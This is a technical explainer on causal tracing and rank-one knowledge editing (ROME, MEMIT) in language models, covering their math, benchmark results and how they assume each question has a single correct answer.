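# The single-answer assumption in causal tracing and knowledge editing

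## How do causal tracing and rank-one editing work?

Causal tracing and knowledge editing are techniques for finding and changing the facts a large language model learned in training. Causal tracing looks for the internal states that recall of a fact depends on. Knowledge editing changes some of the model's weights so that the model gives a new answer to one question, ideally without changing its answers to other questions. Researchers use these techniques to study how neural networks store knowledge, and they hope to correct outdated or false facts without retraining.

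*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing for facts and Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), an editor built on the tracing results. A successor, MEMIT, writes thousands of facts at once. ROME is still in use. *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of editing moral judgements, ran it on GPT-2 XL and Llama-2-7b.

The facts in this early work each have one short correct answer, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. Plenty of other questions have many correct answers, such as which cities are in France, or too many to list, such as what people eat. Whether the methods also work for such questions depends on what they compute.

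### Inside the model

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", a good model gives "Paris" a high probability.

To get there, the model keeps a vector, the hidden state, for each token position and updates it layer by layer. GPT-2 XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter model in most of the 2022 experiments, has 48 layers. Write $h_i^{(l)}$ for the hidden state at position $i$ after layer $l$. Each layer adds two terms to it:

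$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

The term $a_i^{(l)}$ comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text. The term $m_i^{(l)}$ comes from a feed-forward block, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on one position at a time. After the last layer, a matrix turns the last position's hidden state into one score per vocabulary token. The softmax function then turns these scores into positive probabilities that add up to 1, so one token can gain probability only if others lose it.

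Editing takes place in the MLP, which consists of two matrices with a nonlinear function $\sigma$ between them:

$$k_i^{(l)} = \sigma\big(W_{fc}^{(l)}\,u_i^{(l)}\big), \qquad m_i^{(l)} = W_{proj}^{(l)}\,k_i^{(l)}$$

Here $u_i^{(l)}$ is the sum of $h_i^{(l-1)}$ and $a_i^{(l)}$ after rescaling. The vector $k_i^{(l)}$ that enters the output matrix $W_{proj}$ is the key, and the vector $m_i^{(l)}$ that comes out is the value. (Attention has keys and values of its own, which have nothing to do with these.)

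### Triples and relation types

Researchers who study knowledge editing represent a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, $(s, r, o)$, for example (Eiffel Tower, located in, Paris). The subject and relation together form a question, and the object is the answer. To ask a model the question, researchers insert the subject into a template for the relation and look at how the model continues the text.

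Relations differ in how many answers they allow. The usual classification goes back to 2013 and to work on knowledge bases, which are large databases of triples. Bordes, Usunier and colleagues, in *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data*, sorted relations by how many subjects go with an object and how many objects go with a subject. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing*, carried the scheme over to editing. It has four types:

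- One-to-one: each subject has one object and each object one subject, as with capitals and their countries.
- Many-to-one: many subjects share an object, but each has only one. Kafka wrote several books, and *The Trial* has one author.
- One-to-many: a subject has several objects, each of which belongs to that subject alone. Apple developed the iPhone and other products besides.
- Many-to-many: there are several on both sides, as with actors and the films they appeared in.

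The Eiffel Tower's city is a many-to-one case, since Paris has other landmarks and the tower has no other city.

In practice, relations are sorted into these types by averages. Bordes and colleagues took FB15k, a subset of the knowledge base Freebase with 14,951 entities and 1,345 relations, and calculated the average number of subjects per object and of objects per subject for each relation. They labelled an average below 1.5 "one" and anything higher "many", so a relation with 1.2 subjects per object and 3.2 objects per subject was one-to-many. A relation labelled "one" can still have a few subjects with two or three objects. They found that 26.2% of the relations were one-to-one, 28.3% many-to-one, 22.7% one-to-many and 22.8% many-to-many. In the last two groups, which together make up 45.5% of the relations, a subject typically has more than one correct object.

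### Causal tracing, step by step

Causal tracing is a form of causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for estimating how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. Here the cause is the subject's name in the prompt, the effect is the probability of the right answer, and the intermediate variables are the hidden states. In the Eiffel Tower prompt, the object $o$ is Paris. The procedure runs the model three times.

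1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally. The experimenter saves every hidden state and notes the probability of Paris, $\mathbb{P}[o]$.
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings (the initial vectors) of the subject's tokens, "Eiffel Tower", and lets the model carry on. The words of the relation stay intact, so the prompt still asks for a city, but much of the information about which landmark it concerns has gone. The probability of Paris falls to $\mathbb{P}_*[o]$.
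3. In the corrupted-with-restoration run, the noise is the same, except that at one position and one layer the experimenter overwrites the hidden state with its saved clean copy. All later computation proceeds from there without further interference. The probability of Paris is now $\mathbb{P}_{*,\,\text{clean } h_i^{(l)}}[o]$.

Two differences summarise the runs. The total effect is the damage that the noise does:

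$$\text{TE} = \mathbb{P}[o] - \mathbb{P}_*[o]$$

The indirect effect of a state is the part of the damage that restoring this one state repairs:

$$\text{IE} = \mathbb{P}_{*,\,\text{clean } h_i^{(l)}}[o] - \mathbb{P}_*[o]$$

In a made-up example, Paris has probability 0.60 in the clean run, 0.05 under noise, and 0.35 under noise with the clean state restored at "Tower" in one middle layer. The total effect is 0.55, and the indirect effect of that state is 0.30. Repeating the restoration for every position and layer gives a grid of indirect effects, which researchers usually draw as a heat map.

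Meng and colleagues drew the noise from a Gaussian distribution with three times the standard deviation of ordinary token embeddings, because much weaker noise made the gap between the clean and corrupted runs too small for useful measurements. They averaged the results over ten noise samples per prompt.

### What the 2022 traces found

The main experiment traced 1,000 factual statements through GPT-2 XL. Meng and colleagues picked statements that the model already completed correctly, meaning that the correct object appeared in its most likely continuation before any other capitalised word. On these prompts, the correct token had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.47% in the corrupted run. They report an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points.

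Indirect effects were high at two places in the grid. The late site, in the last layers at the last token of the prompt, was expected because the model's prediction comes from that position. The early site is in the middle layers at the last token of the subject ("Tower" in the example), well before the model has processed the rest of the question. The average indirect effect there peaked at 8.7 points, at layer 15, so restoring a single clean vector repaired almost half of the damage.

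To see which component was responsible, the team restored MLP outputs and attention outputs separately. Restoring a single layer's output made hardly any difference, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs had an indirect effect of up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Attention had the larger effect at the end of the prompt.

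They then repeated the third run, again restoring a clean hidden state at the subject, but froze the MLP outputs at that position to their corrupted values so that the restored information could not pass through the MLPs. Restoring states in the lowest layers now had almost no effect, while restoring states in higher layers kept most of its effect. Freezing attention in the same way did not cause this change. This suggests that the information in the early states has to pass through the middle MLPs before it can help produce the answer.

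Individual facts do not all follow the average pattern. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was "Windows", at the start of the name, and the model's prediction of where "Mitsubishi Electric" is headquartered did not depend on the word "Electric". The average pattern also appeared in GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion), but with peaks at different layers.

From these results, Meng and colleagues hypothesized that the middle MLPs store facts by taking in a vector that encodes the subject and producing vectors that encode its properties. In their account, these vectors add up in the hidden state, and attention in the higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any one of the middle MLP layers could store any given fact. Later work, including *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), has questioned how much tracing reveals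 about where to edit, but a family of editors is based on the hypothesis. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) includes ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit and PMET in this family. The paper reports running causal tracing on 100 prompts to check that the pattern also held in a two-layer toy model before applying the editors to it.

### ROME: one fact, one matrix

If a middle-layer MLP recalls facts about a subject, editing its weights should change what the model recalls. ROME tests this by editing the output matrix $W_{proj}$ of a single MLP layer. In GPT-2 XL it edits layer 18, which is at about the centre of the MLP effect in the causal traces.

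The method treats the matrix as a linear associative memory, an idea from the early 1970s. Suppose the columns of a matrix $K$ are many keys, and the columns of $V$ are the corresponding values. A matrix $W$ that makes $WK$ as close as possible to $V$ acts as a lookup table, because multiplying $W$ by a key gives roughly the right value. This approach isn't specific to transformers, the architecture behind the GPT models. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) reports ROME edits on Mamba, a language model with a different architecture.

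Suppose the edit is to make the model say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. ROME uses a key $k_*$ that represents the Eiffel Tower and a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Rome". It then changes $W$ so that $W$ maps $k_*$ to $v_*$.

The key is the vector that normally enters $W_{proj}$ at the last token of the subject. That vector shifts a little with whatever text comes before the subject, so ROME averages it over several short random prefixes $x_j$, which the model itself generates:

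$$k_* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} k(x_j + s)$$

The function $k(x)$ returns the vector after the nonlinearity. The paper describes 50 prefixes of 2 to 10 tokens in its main text, but 20 in its appendix (ten of 5 tokens and ten of 10). Leaving out the prefixes lowered the overall editing score from 89.2 to 86.1. The texts end with the subject, so the key does not depend on the relation.

The relation comes in with the value. ROME holds the weights fixed, substitutes a trial vector $z$ for the MLP's output at the last subject token, and adjusts $z$ by gradient descent to minimise this loss:

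$$\mathcal{L}(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log \mathbb{P}_{G(m_i := z)}\left[o^* \mid x_j + p\right] \;+\; D_{KL}\!\left(\mathbb{P}_{G(m_{i'} := z)}[x \mid p'] \,\middle\|\, \mathbb{P}_{G}[x \mid p']\right)$$

$G(m_i := z)$ denotes the model with $z$ in place of the normal output, $p$ is the factual prompt, and $o^*$ is the new object, Rome. The first term is small when the model gives Rome a high probability after the prompt, again with various prefixes added. The second is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It compares the model's continuations of "Eiffel Tower is a" with and without $z$, which discourages vectors that change the model's description of what the Eiffel Tower is. The optimisation takes at most 20 steps, and the best $z$ becomes $v_*$.

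Inserting the pair is a matter of linear algebra. ROME looks for a new matrix $\hat{W}$ that disturbs the old memory as little as possible while returning exactly $v_*$ for $k_*$:

$$\text{minimise } \|\hat{W}K - V\| \quad \text{such that} \quad \hat{W}k_* = v_*$$

The original matrix, as the least-squares solution without the constraint, satisfies $WKK^T = VK^T$. With the constraint and a vector $\Lambda$ of Lagrange multipliers, the condition becomes $\hat{W}KK^T = VK^T + \Lambda k_*^T$. Subtracting the one equation from the other, and writing $C$ for $KK^T$, leaves

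$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ cancels the denominator and leaves $v_*$, which confirms the result. For any other key $k$, the edit changes the output by $\Lambda$ times the scalar $(C^{-1}k_*)^T k$, so the output stays the same when this scalar is zero and changes substantially when it is large.

*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) explains that the added term is a rank-one matrix because it is a column vector times a row vector, hence the method's name. Nobody has the true $K$ from the model's training, so ROME estimates $C$ from 100,000 key vectors collected while the model processes Wikipedia text. The estimate only needs to be correct up to a constant factor, since any such factor cancels between $\Lambda$ and $C^{-1}k_*$. The whole edit takes about two seconds on one GPU.

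Meng and colleagues include the Rome edit among the demonstrations on their project page. After the edit, the model continues a prompt about travelling from Berlin to the Eiffel Tower as if the trip led to Rome, and it suggests places in Rome when given a prompt about nearby sights.

### MEMIT: many facts, several layers

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma et al., 2022) extended the approach to large batches of edits. Its method, MEMIT, starts from a list of edit requests $(s_i, r_i, o_i)$, in which each subject and relation pair may have only one object.

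ROME's exact constraint suits a single new pair. For a batch, MEMIT drops the constraint and adds the new associations to the least-squares problem next to the old ones. Stack the old keys as the columns of a matrix $K_0$ and their values in $M_0$, and do the same for the new pairs with $K_1$ and $M_1$. The edited matrix $W_1$ is the one that makes the total squared error on both sets smallest:

$$\text{minimise } \|\hat{W}K_0 - M_0\|^2 + \|\hat{W}K_1 - M_1\|^2$$

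Let $R = M_1 - W_0K_1$ be the error that the old weights $W_0$ make on the new pairs. The solution is $W_1 = W_0 + \Delta$ with

$$\Delta = R\,K_1^T\left(C_0 + K_1K_1^T\right)^{-1}, \qquad C_0 = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[kk^T\right]$$

The expectation is again estimated from sample text. The factor $\lambda$ sets the weight of the old memories relative to the new ones, and Meng and colleagues used 15,000 for GPT-J. Higher values preserve more of the model's previous behaviour but make the edits weaker.

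For a batch of one, MEMIT's formula differs from ROME's only in the denominator. Let $q = k^T C_0^{-1} k$, where $k$ is the new key. ROME divides by $q$ and reaches the target value exactly. MEMIT divides by $1 + q$, so it moves only the fraction $q/(1+q)$ of the way from the old value to the target, and the scale of $C_0$ matters, unlike in ROME.

MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers. In GPT-J these are layers 3 to 8, which causal tracing had picked out as the range where the MLPs matter most. For each fact, MEMIT first finds a hidden state $z_i$ at the last of these layers that makes the new object likely, using a loss like the first term of ROME's. At layer 3, it writes a sixth of the gap between the current hidden state and $z_i$ into the MLP. It then recomputes the activations, writes a fifth of the remaining gap at layer 4, and continues in this way up to layer 8, where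 it writes all of the gap that remains.

### Efficacy, generalization and locality

A useful edit changes the model's answer even when the prompt is reworded, and leaves other facts unchanged. Editing papers therefore report three scores, which Xu and colleagues illustrate with an edit that changes the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to London.

Efficacy is the share of edits after which the model answers the edited prompt with the new object, here London. Generalization is the same share for paraphrases of that prompt, such as "What is the location of the Eiffel Tower?". Locality, which the ROME and MEMIT papers call specificity, is the share of prompts outside the edit's scope that keep their original answer. For example, the model should still answer "Where is the Louvre?" with Paris.

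There are two ways to decide whether a prompt "yields" an answer. The stricter one, which Xu and colleagues use, requires the object to be the model's most probable output. For efficacy, with $f^*$ as the edited model, that is

$$\mathbb{1}\left[\operatorname{argmax}_o\, P_{f^*}(o \mid p) = o^*\right]$$

The other measure comes from CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false facts that Meng and colleagues built to test ROME. An edit counts as effective if $\mathbb{P}[o^*] > \mathbb{P}[o^c]$, where $o^*$ is the new object and $o^c$ is the original correct one, regardless of the probability assigned to the rest of the vocabulary. Paraphrases are scored the same way, while locality requires $\mathbb{P}[o^c] > \mathbb{P}[o^*]$.

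CounterFact takes its locality prompts from close neighbours of the subject, because a linear edit is most likely to spill over onto similar keys. For the Eiffel Tower, these neighbours are other things in Paris, such as the Louvre or the Champs-Élysées. The older zsRE benchmark tests locality on a randomly chosen unrelated fact. On that test, plain fine-tuning looked almost as harmless as ROME, scoring 23.2% against 24.2% for both ROME and the unedited model.

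The methods' scores differ clearly on CounterFact. The table gives three scores as percentages, with their harmonic mean in the last column. Meng and colleagues measured the single edits, and the MEMIT paper, also by Meng and colleagues, reports the batches of 10,000 edits. "Constrained fine-tuning" limits how far any weight can move.

| Model and editor | Edits at once | Efficacy | Generalization | Locality | Combined |
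|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | – | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| GPT-2 XL, fine-tuning | 1 | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| GPT-2 XL, constrained fine-tuning | 1 | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 1 | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 1 | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 | 91.5 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 10,000 | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 50.3 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 10,000 | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 85.8 |

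Fine-tuning teaches the model the new fact but damages its answers about neighbouring subjects. Constrained fine-tuning protects those answers but generalizes less well to paraphrases of the new fact. For a single fact, ROME does well on both neighbouring subjects and paraphrases, but it can only apply a long list of edits one at a time, and its scores had begun to fall by 32 edits. For small batches, ROME still generalizes slightly better than MEMIT, which Meng and colleagues attribute to ROME's exact constraint.

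## Where do these methods assume that a question has one answer?

Causal tracing, ROME, MEMIT and the tests for them all use the symbol $o$ for exactly one object. They assume that each pair of subject and relation has one correct object, so one target can stand for the whole fact. This single-answer assumption is present in the probability that tracing measures, the likelihood that editing maximises, the definition of an edit, and the test data. Removing it from one of these does not remove it from the others.

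### The traced probability

The total effect and the indirect effect are both differences in the probability of one object, $\mathbb{P}[o]$. In the 2022 traces by Meng and colleagues, the correct token had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run, which left 73% for other tokens. Some of that 73% may have gone to wrong answers, some to ordinary words that could continue the sentence, and, if a question has several right answers, some to the other right answers. $\mathbb{P}[o]$ is the same however the 73% is divided among them.

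The selection of prompts also matters, because Meng and colleagues traced only sentences that GPT-2 XL had completed with the object recorded in CounterFact. If a record for "France contains the city of" had Lyon as its object and the model wrote Paris, the prompt would drop out of the sample even though the answer was right. For GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, they reused the same prompts and removed the cases where the larger model would have predicted a different word. A different word can be an error, a synonym or a second correct answer, and this filter removes all three. The filter is a sensible way to find facts a model knows, but it makes the published averages a poor guide to questions on which a model spreads its probability over several good answers.

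### The optimised object

The main term of ROME's loss, $-\log \mathbb{P}[o^*]$, reaches its minimum of zero only when the new object $o^*$ has all the probability. The search for a value vector stops early if the loss falls to 0.05. Since the other term of the loss cannot be negative, the new object then has a probability of at least $e^{-0.05}$, or about 95% (as a geometric mean over the prompts), and all other continuations share the rest.

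After single ROME edits on GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues found that the new object's probability exceeded the old object's by 97.9 percentage points on average, so all other continuations, right or wrong, had at most 2.1% on average between them. On paraphrases of the edited prompt, the gap was 62.7 points, so other continuations could have had up to 37.3%.

A successful edit should make the model nearly certain which city the Eiffel Tower is in. That much certainty is a problem when the question is to name a city in France, because a model that gives Lyon a 98% probability will hardly ever name Paris. The second term of ROME's loss doesn't prevent this, because it only covers how the model describes the subject, not other answers to the edited question. MEMIT's search also maximises the likelihood of one object per request.

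### The definition of an edit

The ROME paper defines an edit as a replacement: a new triple $(s, r, o^*)$ takes the place of the current triple $(s, r, o^c)$. With one correct object, this is unambiguous, since the new answer makes the old one false. The MEMIT paper has to define a whole list of edits, and there Meng and colleagues state the assumption formally:

$$\mathcal{E} = \{(s_i, r_i, o_i) \mid i\} \quad \text{such that} \quad \nexists\, i,j:\; (s_i = s_j) \wedge (r_i = r_j) \wedge (o_i \neq o_j)$$

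In words, no two requests on the list may have the same subject and relation but different objects. The purpose is to exclude conflicting requests. Meng and colleagues explain that if an edit makes baseball Michael Jordan's sport, the list cannot also associate him with professional soccer. (Jordan is an awkward example, because he really did play professional baseball for a season as well as basketball.)

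The condition allows requests about both Jordan's sport and his birthplace, because these are different relations. It also allows any number of subjects to share an object. It excludes a list containing both (France, has city, Lyon) and (France, has city, Marseille), even though both triples are true.

MEMIT's algebra shows what would happen to such a pair. The key for a request depends only on the subject, so both requests would have the same key $k$ but different target values, $m_1$ for Lyon and $m_2$ for Marseille. One matrix can return only one vector for one key. The two squared errors add up to

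$$\|\hat{W}k - m_1\|^2 + \|\hat{W}k - m_2\|^2 = 2\left\|\hat{W}k - \tfrac{m_1 + m_2}{2}\right\|^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\|m_1 - m_2\|^2$$

The last term does not depend on $\hat{W}$, so the update would aim for the midpoint between the two targets. MEMIT optimises each target separately and never checks what the model does at the midpoint, which might make both cities likely, or neither. This can't be the whole reason for the condition, because Jordan's sport and his birthplace also share a key, and the condition allows that pair. The condition is a logical one that treats two different objects as a contradiction, which is right for birthplaces but wrong for cities.

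*SetKE* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on editing several objects together, objects to the usual notation for edits. Its example is the Roman Empire, which had territory in both Europe and Asia. If someone wants to change Europe to Africa and leave Asia alone, the notation records only a change from Europe to Africa, just as it would if Europe were the only answer. The paper proposes writing the edit as a change from one set to another, here from {Europe, Asia} to {Africa, Asia}.

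### One answer, one token, one wording

Paris is the only correct answer to the Eiffel Tower question, it is a single token, and it has one usual spelling. A method can require some of these properties without the others.

The 2022 traces assume a single answer, because they follow the probability of one particular token. MEMIT's loss allows the object to span several tokens, since the probability of a phrase is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. Each request still specifies only one phrase as the object.

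Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, go further. They update models by fine-tuning small added matrices, a technique called LoRA, and then look for damage to other facts. To check that an update has worked, they compare candidate answers $y$ to a question $q$ by their joint log-probability, which handles answers of any length:

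$$S_\theta(y \mid q) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \mathbb{P}_\theta(y_t \mid q, y_{<t})$$

When they check the other facts, they ignore case and punctuation and accept the known aliases of an entity, so "USA" can count as "United States". This allows an answer to have more than one token and more than one wording, but each question still has a single entity as its answer. Conversely, adding up the next-token probabilities of Paris, Lyon and Nice would allow several answers but still require each to be one token in one spelling.

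The same word can also refer to several things. One CounterFact edit changes what Frank Jakobsen plays to "pastoral." In Wikidata, the knowledge base behind the dataset, this refers to pastoral music, but the prompts do not mention music. After the ROME edit, Meng and colleagues found that GPT-2 XL wrote about pastoral landscapes and GPT-J about grazing livestock, so both models produced text related to the word but not to its intended meaning.

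### How researchers built the test data

Researchers often test a model's knowledge by leaving the object of a triple blank and seeing how the model fills it in, as Petroni and colleagues did with their LAMA benchmark (2019). ParaRel (Elazar et al., 2021) contains expert-written prompts for 38 relations, with several phrasings of each. Its facts come from T-REx, a collection that matches knowledge-base triples to text.

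To build each CounterFact record, Meng and colleagues took a true triple from ParaRel and drew a false object from the objects that ParaRel lists for the same relation. They added one prompt for the edit, two paraphrases and ten prompts about neighbouring subjects. They describe no step that removes subjects with several correct objects. For such a subject, the "false" object could also be true, as it would be if Asia replaced Europe in the Roman Empire example.

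zsRE has a different origin. Levy and colleagues created it in 2017 for relation extraction, the task of finding facts in text. De Cao and colleagues adapted it for editing in 2021, and Mitchell and colleagues then added the unrelated facts that serve as its locality test.

Before testing MEMIT on CounterFact, Meng and colleagues removed the records that violated their no-conflict condition. MEMIT's scores for 10,000 edits therefore come from a list in which no question has two different new answers.

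Wei and colleagues counted how often records in these datasets overlap, and the table gives their counts for three datasets. They call a triple normal if it shares at most one part with another triple. A triple can be counted in more than one column, and the table leaves out two smaller categories (triples that share subject and object, and exact duplicates).

| Dataset | Triples | Same subject and relation, different object | Same relation and object, different subject | Normal |
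|---|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE | 10,000 | 0 | 902 | 8,066 |
| ParaRel | 27,738 | 2,242 | 23,241 | 2,023 |
| CounterFact | 10,000 | 315 | 9,376 | 592 |

Only 5.92% of the triples in CounterFact are normal, meaning that they don't overlap with others, and Wei and colleagues conclude that overlap is pervasive in the datasets researchers use for editing. Their conclusion holds for overlap in general, but nearly all the overlap in CounterFact is many-to-one, as when several landmarks are in Paris. This is hard to avoid because each relation has on average 645 records but only 60 different objects, so about eleven records share each object. ROME and MEMIT were designed for many-to-one facts.

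The kind of overlap that challenges the single-answer assumption is much rarer. It affects 3.2% of the triples in CounterFact, 8.1% of those in ParaRel and none in zsRE. In the two versions of MQuAKE, a benchmark whose questions combine several facts, Wei and colleagues found 28 cases among 11,086 triples. They say that only this kind affects the result of an edit, because triples that differ in subject or relation lead to different prompts.

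These counts can also miss questions with several correct answers. They show how often a dataset records two objects for one question, but a dataset may record only one of the correct answers. One of the ROME paper's examples changes Pierre Curie's area of work from physics to medicine, but a scientist can work in more than one field. The count of zero for zsRE therefore doesn't prove that each of its questions has only one answer.

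Wei and colleagues searched Wikidata for questions with several objects for their dataset, EditSet, and found them under 710 relations. They found about 40,900 questions with at least three objects each under just 31 common relations that also occur in CounterFact and ParaRel. The standard test sets contain few one-to-many facts, even though many exist within the relations that editing researchers already use.

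### Reasons for leaving such questions out

Zhang and colleagues have a good reason to exclude relations such as HasChild. If a question has several valid objects, an answer that differs from the label may still be correct. Their main measure is the share of facts that a model gets right before an update and wrong afterwards. Suppose someone has two children, and the model names the elder before the update and the younger after it. If the label lists only the elder, the measure counts the second answer as damage, although it's correct and the model may have forgotten nothing.

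One knowledge graph contains 432,562 facts under 39 relations and covers only questions with a unique or clearly primary answer. Allowing primary answers lets in questions that could otherwise have several. For example, the relation DevelopedByPrimary gives Mojang Studios as the answer for Minecraft. Many products have more than one developer, but asking for the main one leaves a single answer.

A study could instead accept any member of the answer set, meaning all the objects that are correct for a given subject and relation. But if the knowledge base is missing some of those objects, the study will count them as errors when the model gives them. Excluding relations with several correct answers is therefore safer for a study that counts errors, though the study then provides no evidence about how updates affect those relations.

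Gupta, Mondal and colleagues (2023) complained in *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* that researchers had evaluated editing methods only on encyclopedic statements with a single correct answer. Encyclopedic relations, such as birthplace or employer, hold between named entities and can be looked up in a reference work. Commonsense relations concern everyday things and events, and can have several valid answers. An apple can be green, red, yellow, white or something in between, though it can't be transparent, and valid completions of "People eat" include rice, meat and bread.

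The complaint is slightly too strong as a description of the data, since CounterFact contains some questions with several recorded objects. But it fairly describes the tests, which score every record against one new object. In the MEMIT paper, Meng and colleagues, who developed the methods, list spatial and temporal reasoning, mathematical, linguistic and procedural knowledge, and symmetric relations as things their triples do not cover, but they do not list relations with several objects.

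The usual ways of handling questions with several correct answers don't work for commonsense. Excluding such questions would remove most of the subject, "What do people eat?" has no primary answer, and nobody can list every correct answer. Gupta and colleagues instead gave the model complete statements, such as "Soil absorbs oil", and asked it to judge each one True or False, so that each prompt had one correct answer.

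## What does causal tracing measure when several answers are right?

Causal tracing measures how the probability of one object changes. When a question has several right answers, restoring an internal state can bring back others without changing that object's probability.

Suppose the prompt is "The colour of an apple is" and the answer set consists of red, green and yellow, each a single token. The experimenter traces two internal states, A and B. The probabilities in this example are invented:

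| Run | Red | Green | Yellow | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Damaged | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Damaged, state A restored | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Damaged, state B restored | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

Tracing the probability of "red" alone gives state A an indirect effect of 0 and state B an indirect effect of 0.35. A heat map of these effects would show B as important and leave A blank. Yet restoring A raises the chance of a right answer from 15% to 70%, while restoring B raises it only to 50%. Tracing the probability of the whole answer set therefore reverses the ranking, with an indirect effect of 0.55 for A and 0.35 for B.

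The two measures are related in a simple way. Write $O$ for the answer set and $\mathbb{P}[O]$ for its total probability. Since $\mathbb{P}[O]$ is a sum over the members of the set, the indirect effect on the set is also a sum:

$$\text{IE}_O = \sum_{o \in O} \text{IE}_o$$

State A's total of 0.55 is the sum of 0 for red, 0.40 for green and 0.15 for yellow, so tracing only red gives 0. A birthplace has only one right answer, so tracing that answer gives the same result as summing over all right answers.

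The terms can also have opposite signs. For example, a third state might change the damaged probabilities to 0.12 for red, 0.02 for green and 0.01 for yellow. Its effect would be 0.07 on red and 0 on the set, because it only moves probability from green and yellow to red. That state may help the model choose between colours, but it would not help the model recall which colours apples have. Tracing a single object is therefore a reasonable way to study the choice, but it can identify the wrong states when used to study recall.

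### Why many answers make a trace look weak

A restoration that fully recovers the clean distribution raises an object's probability from $\mathbb{P}_*[o]$ to $\mathbb{P}[o]$. Its indirect effect then equals the total effect, which cannot be larger than $\mathbb{P}[o]$. If a country has twenty equally likely cities and the model considers nothing else, each city has a clean probability of 0.05. With a damaged probability near zero, even a state that restores everything has an effect of at most about 0.05 on any one city. Its effect on the whole set is close to 1. (A single restoration can overshoot the clean value, as state A does for green, so 0.05 is the limit for recovering the clean distribution and not for every conceivable restoration.)

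Even if tracing fully restored one city's probability in the twenty-city question, the effect would be smaller than the average peak of 8.7 points in the 2022 traces. Averaging such questions with single-answer ones would make their effects even harder to see, because facts with one probable answer would contribute most of the total.

Low probabilities also hide states that work against an answer. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes this problem in GPT-2 small. Activation patching means overwriting a model's internal states, and causal tracing is one form of it. The model had to complete sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the answer is Mary. Earlier research had identified two attention heads, components of the attention layers, that lower the probability of the right name.

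When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the prompt by swapping one name for the other, the right name kept a probability of 3%, so restoring a state could lower it by at most 3 percentage points. One of the two harmful heads scored −0.022, just short of the detection threshold of about −0.027. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability fell to 0.05% and they detected neither head. Each answer in a set of twenty right answers starts out improbable, so noise easily pushes its probability so close to zero that restoring a harmful state can barely lower it further.

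### Other ways to score a trace

An experimenter can keep the three runs and change only the score used to compare them. The table shows several such scores for the apple example. The last row treats all tokens other than the three colours as one category.

| Score | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of red | 0.00 | 0.35 |
| Summed probability of the set | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Log-mean probability of the set | 1.54 | 1.20 |
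| Normalised effect on red | 0% | 100% |
| Normalised effect on the set | 73% | 47% |
| Reduction in divergence from the clean run | 0.83 | 0.78 |

**Summing the probabilities** of all the correct answers is the most direct repair, but somebody has to list those answers. If the list omits yellow, the score leaves out any probability that a state restores to yellow. The sum also doesn't show how the model divides the probability among the answers, so a model that gives red 0.70 gets the same score as one that spreads 0.70 over three colours.

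A subtler problem is that the sum rises whenever a state makes colour words more likely in general, including blue and purple. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) call this unspecificity in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. It also affects the probability of a single answer. They also point out that probabilities respond unevenly to changes inside the model. Adding 2 to a token's score before the softmax can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting probability.

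Their preferred remedy is the logit difference, which subtracts the score of a wrong answer from the score of the right one, so anything that raises both cancels out. Zhang and Nanda also recommend it. With several right answers, though, the result depends heavily on which answer is chosen as the "wrong" one. If the experimenter subtracts green from red in the apple example, state A gets −2.20 and B gets 2.08. A now looks harmful because green counts as an error.

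**Log-mean probability.** Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Partially Conflicts with Skills*, used a score that allows for more than one acceptable string. They gave models a written procedure together with retrieved text that partly contradicted it, such as a guide to vegan cooking and a tiramisu recipe with eggs. For each task they listed acceptable wordings of the valid answer and of the invalid answer that the retrieved text supported. Writing $\ell(y \mid q)$ for the joint log-probability of wording $y$ after text $q$, the score of a set $Y$ is

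$$s(Y \mid q) = \log\left(\frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{y \in Y} \exp \ell(y \mid q)\right)$$

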